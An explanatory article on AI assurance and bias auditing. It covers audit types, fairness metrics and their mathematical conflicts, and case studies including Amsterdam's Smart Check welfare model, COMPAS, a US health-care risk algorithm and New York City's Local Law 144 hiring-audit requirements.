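# How AI assurance addresses bias, opacity, safety failures and unclear accountability

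## What is AI assurance, and which problems is it meant to solve?

AI assurance is the practice of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reporting the result to others. The term comes from accountancy, where an outside firm examines a company's accounts so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. Its main forms are audits, impact assessments and certification. Supporters offer these as remedies for four problems: unfair treatment of groups, systems that outsiders cannot understand, products that injure people, and harm that nobody is held responsible for.

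An AI system usually involves at least two parties, a developer that builds it and a deployer that uses it on people or sells it to them. The deployer often cannot see how the developer trained or tested the system, and the people it ranks or advises see even less. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, divides this difficulty into two problems. Someone has to find out whether the system deserves trust, and then get the evidence to others in a form they can use.

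### The five steps of an assurance exercise

CDEI took a list of five elements of assurance from accounting: three parties (whoever is responsible for the system, the practitioner who examines it and the user of the result), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. The list ends there, but what happens after the conclusion matters at least as much to a person the system has harmed. It therefore helps to think of assurance as five steps: choosing criteria, gathering evidence, judging, reporting, and acting on the report.

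A hypothetical council has more families on its waiting list than homes to let. It buys software that gives each household a priority score from 0 to 100, and households that score above 70 get the next homes.

The council has to decide what a good score would be before anyone looks at results. As the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The council might require that, among households its caseworkers have independently judged urgent, the share scoring above 70 differs by no more than five percentage points between those with a disabled member and those without. It might also require that every applicant can get the reasons for their score. Without such criteria, the supplier could announce that its software reproduces 94% of the council's past decisions, which may be true but doesn't show whether it scores disabled tenants fairly.

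The auditor then gathers evidence by running last year's 250 urgent cases through the software, reading the supplier's documents and interviewing housing officers. If the supplier will release only cases it has chosen itself, all later findings depend on trusting the supplier. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly similar real case, in which the researchers tried out an assurance procedure on a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed seven people, three of them intended users, and learned that three successive teams had worked on the tool. One user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effect on people but had no way to get it. The researchers did not collect the tool's data or performance figures, so their trial could reveal weaknesses in how people had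 built the tool but not whether it ranked families well. Evidence can also be false. CDEI cites as a warning the case of Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to display false emissions figures in testing.

The auditor then has to judge the results. Suppose that 160 of the 200 urgent households without a disabled member (80%) pass 70, as do 30 of the 50 with a disabled member (60%). The 20-point gap exceeds the five-point limit, so the software fails. If the auditor only reported the figures with some remarks on context, the council could interpret them as it liked. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on each one. An unambiguous opinion can still be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top grade to mortgage-backed securities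 while ignoring the chance that many of the loans would go bad together.

The finding also has to reach people who can use it, in this case councillors, housing officers and applicants. Lam and colleagues report that most AI auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with the client. If the housing audit stays in the supplier's files, a family that the software wrongly ranked low has no grounds to appeal.

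Last, somebody has to act on the findings. The council suspends the score, has the supplier correct it, tests it again and reviews the cases of the 20 urgent households with a disabled member that fell below the line. If nobody has the power or the duty to do this, the council knows the system is unfair but keeps using it.

### Audits, assessments and certificates

The practices that go under the name of assurance differ in what they examine, when, and what comes out at the end.

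| Practice | What it examines | When | Who carries it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A system or organisation, against set criteria | Usually once the system is in use | An internal team, a hired firm or an independent outsider | A reported finding on how far it meets the criteria |
| Impact assessment | Whom a system may harm, and how | Before use, with later updates | Usually the developer or deployer, sometimes with affected people | A list of risks and planned remedies, or advice to stop |
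| Conformity assessment | A product, service or process, against legal or technical requirements | Usually before it goes on the market | The maker or an outside body, depending on the rules | A demonstration that it does or does not meet them |
| Certification | A product, process, person or organisation, against a standard | After testing or an audit | An independent body | A written statement that it meets the standard |
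| Accreditation | The certifier, tester or inspector | Ideally before others rely on its work | An authoritative body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom | Official confirmation of competence and impartiality |

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the common vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), treats certification and accreditation as parts of conformity assessment. An audit is one way to collect evidence for the assessment. A maker's own statement that its product conforms is called a "declaration", and only an independent body can certify. ISO writes standards but issues no certificates itself, according to its web page *Conformity assessment*. A statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee on its own. Accreditation concerns only the competence of the certifier, so it is not evidence that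 a particular AI product is safe.

People confuse audits and impact assessments more than any other pair. CDEI's blog post *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) describes an audit as a comparison of a system with an existing standard, and an impact assessment as an open-ended inquiry into what might go wrong. An audit of the housing score can establish whether the gap exceeds five points. It will probably miss that families without internet access never finish the application form, because no criterion mentions them. An impact assessment might well catch that, particularly if some of those families take part, but it produces a list of risks rather than a pass or fail.

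"Audit" also covers several narrower exercises. A bias audit examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups, while a compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law. Performance testing measures a system against numerical targets. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a given property, though CDEI points out that no such proof can guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair.

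Kim and colleagues use these words differently. They keep "audit" for an examination of results, mostly done after a system is in use and aimed at finding fault. They use "assurance" for a more constructive review that runs from the first idea onwards, covers how people built the system as well, and includes audits as one part. Their case for starting early rests partly on a second trial, at a large private firm whose staff had made a tool for tagging business documents. The developers had hardly consulted the intended users, and one employee described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool, and an audit of the finished version would have come too late to save the money spent on it.

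### Who does the checking

A supplier's check of its own software carries less weight than the same check by an independent outsider. In a first-party check, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party check, the customer or an auditor working with the organisation examines it. For example, the council might test the score before paying for it. In a third-party check, an independent outsider examines the system.

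Consultants are hard to place in this scheme. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control carries out a first-party check, while a second party is someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer or consumer group. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, instead counts the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties and reserves the third category for organisations with no contract with the developer. Lam and colleagues accept a third-party auditor paid by the audited company if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in finance. An accounting firm paid by the supplier could therefore fall into any of the three classes, depending on its safeguards and the definition used. Knowing who paid for a check and who could have stopped its publication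 is more informative than knowing its class.

Independent reviewers have the disadvantage of knowing the system and the business less well than staff do. They also need the organisation to agree to a review. One of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party review.

### The four problems

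Bias means that a system treats people unfairly because of a characteristic they share, such as sex, race or disability. It may come from the training data or show up only in the outputs. An early example of an outsider finding bias is Joy Buolamwini's research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which uncovered racial and gender bias in AI services from companies including Microsoft and IBM. The remedy usually offered is a bias audit.

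A system is opaque when outsiders cannot find out how it reaches its results. This can happen because the system is too complex for even its users to trace an output to its causes, or because the developer keeps the details secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information would not be enough for the most capable systems, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose audits in which independent experts see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. For public services, the more common proposal is a published impact assessment.

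A safety failure occurs when a product injures people, either because it malfunctions or because its maker overlooked how people would use it. Brundage and colleagues are concerned about dangers including false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. The usual assurance methods for safety failures are testing, conformity assessment and certification, which are already common for physical products.

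Accountability is unclear when harm has occurred and no person or organisation has to explain it, put it right or pay for it. According to CDEI, this can happen when developers say they only supply a tool that the buyer must use properly, while the buyer's executives say the developers must make it work. Theories of accountability differ on what a proper answer would require, but the practical proposals are similar. Compliance audits can check whether people followed the rules, and impact assessments can record who accepted which risk. Kim and colleagues add a chart showing who is responsible at each stage of a system's life.

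One family on the council's list could face all four problems. The score ranks them too low because their son is disabled (bias), and nobody can tell them why (opacity). They stay in a damp flat, where he falls ill (a safety failure), and the council and the supplier blame each other (unclear accountability). A bias audit deals with the first problem but may do nothing about the other three.

### Where the idea came from

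None of these practices began with AI. Business audits originally checked that financial statements were free of material fraud or error, and regulators later extended the idea to tax and data protection. The ISO/IEC vocabulary grew out of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of the methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that impact assessment has a long history in environmental studies and finance. The bias audit comes from social science, where researchers studying discrimination sent employers pairs of equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compared the replies.

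Efforts to apply other sectors' assurance methods to AI gathered pace around 2020. Canada had issued a directive on automated decisions in government in 2019, and in 2020 CDEI began to study how those methods might apply to AI, according to UKAuthority's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation works on AI assurance roadmap*. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) drew on studies of audits outside computing to warn that conflicts of interest could also undermine AI audits. An industry has since developed, with more than 524 companies in the British market in 2024, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). In the United States, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

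### The hope and the doubt

Supporters hope AI assurance will create what CDEI calls justified trust. People can trust a system that does not deserve it and get hurt, or reject one that does and lose the benefit. Good evidence, clearly communicated, should lead people to trust systems as much as they deserve. There is some support for this. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested certain advanced models before release and found safety issues, and Brundage and colleagues report that the developers then addressed them.

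Critics doubt that it usually will. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that identifying and assessing risks does not by itself ensure that anyone avoids them, and Kim and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, conclude that AI audits rarely achieve the accountability they aim for. An audited company has little reason to change if it faces neither public pressure nor a regulator. CDEI also saw a danger that firms would commission assurance selectively, for the sake of their reputation. Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than it is.

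The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* goes further and warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could plausibly happen in court. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list possible support in court among the benefits for developers. That seems a fair reward for taking care if the audit was thorough, but if it was narrow, an injured person has to argue against a company that can show the judge a favourable report.

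## How does a bias test measure unfair treatment, and why do the measures conflict?

A bias test compares how a system treats different groups, so someone first has to decide which people to compare. The council in the housing example looked only at households that its caseworkers had judged urgent. If it had compared all households, or only those scoring above 70, the same software might have passed. Each choice gives a different measure of fairness. Several of these measures are in common use and each is reasonable, but in most real situations no system can satisfy all of them at once.

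Amsterdam ran into this difficulty with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, which it began designing in 2019. The city had good reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities had earlier used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the national government in 2021. Amsterdam tested its own model for bias repeatedly and gave journalists code and documents when they asked. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the results in detail.

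### The model and its training labels

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. An algorithm called Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial check. It calculated a risk score from 15 features of the application and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. For each flagged application, one employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and a third made the final decision, according to the entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

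The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its features, so that staff could see which features raised a score. The features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies, which are features that look neutral but carry information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode does where ethnic groups live in different districts.

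Leaving a characteristic out of a model's data doesn't guarantee fair results. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for people who build models for the city, gives the example of a school admissions model that hardly ever selected foreign applicants. The administrators removed nationality from the data, but the results stayed the same because the model still had the applicants' postcodes. To discover this kind of bias, a tester needs to know each applicant's nationality even though the model doesn't use it.

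A model of this kind learns from past cases labelled with the supposedly right answer. Amsterdam used 3,400 earlier investigations of welfare recipients, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

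### Four measures and two verdicts

Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version of the model, split between applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The published percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 10,000 applicants in each group. A "sound" application is one that staff judged not to need investigation.

| What happened to the application | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
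|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy, and the model flagged it | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Investigation-worthy, and the model missed it | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Sound, but the model flagged it | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Sound, and the model left it alone | 2,261 | 3,928 |

All the usual measures come from these four rows. They differ in which people they count and which total they divide by.

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who does worse |
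|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | What share of sound applications does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

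Equal selection rates are called statistical or demographic parity, and the impact ratio in American hiring audits is a version of this measure. It needs no labels, so bad labels cannot distort it, but for the same reason it does not account for any real difference between the groups. If non-Dutch applicants did make more serious mistakes on their forms, equal selection rates would require the city to overlook some of those mistakes or to investigate more Dutch applicants who had made none.

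The false positive rate matters most to applicants who have done nothing wrong. A non-Dutch person with a sound application had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how to calculate the burden such a gap creates. If every flag brings the same penalty, the average extra penalty on innocent members of the worse-off group is that penalty multiplied by the gap. For example, if every flag led to an investigation that took ten hours of the applicant's time, non-Dutch people with sound applications would lose 1.8 hours more on average than their Dutch counterparts.

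An investigator might care more about the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. By this measure Smart Check was worse for Dutch applicants, because two in five of the flags against them were wrong, compared with one in three for non-Dutch applicants. Lawyers for a Dutch applicant and a non-Dutch applicant could therefore each have cited an accurate statistic in court to show discrimination against their client.

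The names of these measures also cause confusion. The city's handbook gives the formula for the selection rate under the name "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of flags that are correct. An audit report is easy to misread if it gives a percentage without showing how it was calculated.

### Why the measures cannot all agree

The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property the model looks for. Smart Check's base rates follow from the published figures. It wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, which was 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants with sound applications. Sound applications therefore made up 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, of the non-Dutch total, so the base rate was about 60%. The same calculation gives about 47% for Dutch applicants.

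Chouldechova links the base rate to the error measures with an identity, a formula that holds for any system that sorts people into flagged and unflagged:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is one minus the false discovery rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the system flags.

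The formula follows from counting flags in a group of N people. The system correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of people who should not be flagged, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate. For non-Dutch applicants the three factors are 1.48, 0.50 and 0.592, and their product matches the published 43.88%, apart from rounding.

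Suppose the city had improved the model so that, in both groups, it flagged half of the applications that warranted investigation and two out of three flags were correct. With base rates of 60% and 47%, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 22% for Dutch ones. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. To close it, the city would have to let one of the two equal rates differ between the groups or find a model that makes no wrong flags.

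Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a system whose flags are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (the share of true cases it misses). The exceptions are extreme, such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly. In principle, any two of these three measures can be equal across the groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They start from three conditions:

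- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6, 60% truly have the property, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the property get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the property get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so caseworkers who rated applications by hand would face the same limit.

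The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but they allow the gaps to shrink on every measure. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". If Smart Check had caught the same true cases but made only 1,000 wrong flags per 10,000 non-Dutch applicants and 700 per 10,000 Dutch ones, the gap would have shrunk on all four measures. For example, the false positive rates would have been 25% and 13%, and the false discovery rates 22% and 25%. A more accurate model can be fairer by several definitions, so a supplier who blames every gap on a theorem should have to show that no better model was available.

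The trade-off is harder to avoid when accuracy stays the same. COMPAS is a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equally reliable ratings had to produce some gap in error rates.

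The gap is harmful despite the difference in base rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people still had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk rating after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that letting reliability differ may sometimes be better, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. A judge would then have to remember that "high risk" means something different for each group.

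### The city's choice and the pilot

Amsterdam chose to equalise the wrongly flagged share across groups. Its officials reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms people and that groups should share that harm equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions. The choice fits the city's handbook, which advises developers to focus on wrong flags when a model leads to something unpleasant, and on missed cases when it is used to provide help.

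The measure is also more practical, because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of each group. A false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged applications that were sound. Nobody normally investigates unflagged applications, and doing so would impose on innocent people the burden that the city wanted to reduce.

But equalising the wrongly flagged share can still leave a higher false positive rate in the group with proportionally fewer sound applications, because the wrongly flagged share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of sound applications. If the city had brought the non-Dutch wrongly flagged share down to the Dutch 13.70%, a non-Dutch person with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch person. For someone who has filled in the form correctly, the false positive rate seems the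 fairer test.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

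To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among cases that warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among sound cases. A model trained on the adjusted data is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with a need for investigation. Most of the gap by nationality disappeared on the city's chosen measure, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

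Other gaps widened after the correction. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, probably because the rate was already lower for non-Dutch applicants and demanding stronger evidence before flagging them would tend to lower it further. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse after the correction. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not include parenthood.

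In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, with consequences for the applicants. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be than other applicants. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, without finding a noticeably higher proportion of problem cases. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city government's head of social affairs, stopped the pilot at the end of November 2023. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

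Nobody has fully explained what went wrong. The excess of flags probably came from the training data, where more than half the cases were worth investigating. A threshold that suits such data is too low for ordinary applicants. At the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants, almost nine in ten flags would be wrong in a population where 7% of people were worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports considers the excess of flags easy to fix with a higher threshold but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

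Chance may have played some part in the reversal. If the 1,600 applicants had been half women and half men, and the model had wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. A test on a few hundred people per group can detect a large bias but can't establish whether a moderate one exists, and for smaller groups, such as non-Dutch single mothers, the numbers become too small to use.

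### Did the testing fail?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thinks no amount of testing could have saved the project. He had warned officials in a letter that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once. A model corrected for women with a migration background, he argued, may still be unfair to those in certain postcodes. As early as March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, had asked the city to stop. It considered the model "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. On this view, the recommended tools don't deliver what their supporters promise, because the city used all of them and still built an unfair system.

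The opposite reading is that the tests worked. The city decided in advance what it would measure, measured it in real use and stopped when the results were bad. Smart Check's pilot lasted a few months, while the childcare benefits affair went on for six years. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating.

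The second reading seems better, though most of the credit belongs to the live pilot. The earlier tests on past applications had cleared the model. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still contains the claim, based on those tests, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The good results on past applications were a poor guide to what happened a year later. Applicants were spared further harm because the city kept measuring and an official was willing to act.

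The evidence is also in doubt. Lighthouse Reports explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The two accounts also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers. If so, the city had no human benchmark for the months when the bias reversed.

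Cancelling the model didn't make welfare screening fair, either. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the cancellation as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. When only software is tested for bias, an older practice that is no fairer can stay in place.

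### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Of the four measures, only the selection rate does not need labels. The other three depend on the labels being correct, and in Amsterdam the labels were the opinions of city staff. Suppose the staff had been too suspicious of foreigners and had wrongly labelled 1,000 of the 5,971 investigation-worthy non-Dutch applications in the first table. If the model flagged those 1,000 at the same rate as the rest, about 592 flags counted as correct would be wrong. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to 44.5%, making them worse off than Dutch applicants on that measure too. Their base rate would fall from 60% to 50%, close to the Dutch 47%, and much of the apparent conflict between the measures would disappear. An auditor who had only the city's labels could not detect the mislabelling.

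COMPAS has a similar weakness. Its developers wanted to predict who would commit another crime, but the records show only whom the police caught. Chouldechova cites official figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the measured base rates are wrong, and so is any fairness test based on them.

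Sometimes the records are accurate but describe the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm based each patient's risk score on the predicted cost of their future treatment, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

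*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An ordinary error-rate test comparing predicted with actual costs could therefore have missed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by instead comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in the patients' medical data. They also had access to the inner workings of a commercial product, which outside researchers seldom get.

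The effect may differ in size at other hospitals. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The same fault could occur wherever spending is used to measure need. Obermeyer and colleagues quote industry estimates that tools of this class cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

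Researchers have proposed ways to catch a bad target earlier. The 2025 study of health-care data tested a method called AEquity, which compares how readily a model can learn each candidate outcome for each group. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to help choose an outcome less biased than total cost. But the method can rank only recorded outcomes, so if no hospital had kept data on chronic conditions, there would have been nothing to replace cost with.

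Another approach is to draw a causal model, a diagram of what influences what, and ask whether the result would change if the same person had belonged to another group. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue for this in an article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In the health-care case, the diagram would place access to care between illness and cost. Kusner and Loftus admit that several different diagrams can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge. Amsterdam's handbook warns that people rarely agree on the diagram in practice.

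Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that auditors should question a system's purpose before they measure its errors. They want an audit to record who chose the objective, which alternatives those people considered and why the quantity the system predicts is a good stand-in for the social goal. This would have forced the makers of the health-care algorithm to defend their use of costs. A system's purpose is much harder to audit than its error rate, because there is no agreed standard for a legitimate purpose and the client who pays for the audit has usually chosen the purpose already.

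For Smart Check, the question would have been why the city wanted to predict which applicants to investigate at all. De Zwart suggested using the same kind of data to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied for it.

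## What have compulsory bias audits of hiring tools achieved?

Amsterdam's officials chose to test Smart Check for bias and picked the measure themselves. By contrast, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen job applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software, and enforcement began in July 2023. Researchers have since found few published audits and serious gaps in most of them, and they cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

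### What the law requires

An employer must first decide whether its software counts as an "automated employment decision tool". The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a software score the same weight as an interview is therefore outside the law. So is one that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a job.

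If the law covers the tool, the employer needs an independent auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor (the company that sells the tool) or have a financial stake in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers. A vendor can commission an audit and share it with its customers, but each employer is still responsible for making sure that the audit has been done.

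The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. If a tool scores people without selecting them, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and it may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

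The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool, though a general notice on the careers page is enough. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

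Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law. According to the city's guide, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different agency, the City Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. In terms of the five steps of assurance, Local Law 144 requires employers to gather and report evidence, but does not specify how to judge it or what to do about it.

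### The four-fifths rule

Readers usually judge these audits by a federal guideline from the 1970s. American agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group even if it looks neutral. The 40 women in the example put the ratio exactly at the 0.8 threshold, and 39 would lower it to 0.78.

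A difference of one person could easily be chance, so investigators also look at statistical significance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. If 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women are selected, the impact ratio is 0.78 and z is about 1.6, so the gap is not significant. If 500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women are selected, the impact ratio is the same but z is almost 5, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

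The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but it does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. In 2025 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14281, which calls into question the wider legal theory behind the rule, that there can be liability for practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a group. Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's effect on employment law still unclear.

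Some specialists objected to the measure before the law took effect. In the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter argued that an auditor cannot assess bias without asking whether the scores are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. This is a fair point, because a tool that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large audit but would be useless for hiring.

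### Few employers have published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched 391 employers' websites about five months after enforcement began. They looked for audit reports and for notices telling candidates about automated tools. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

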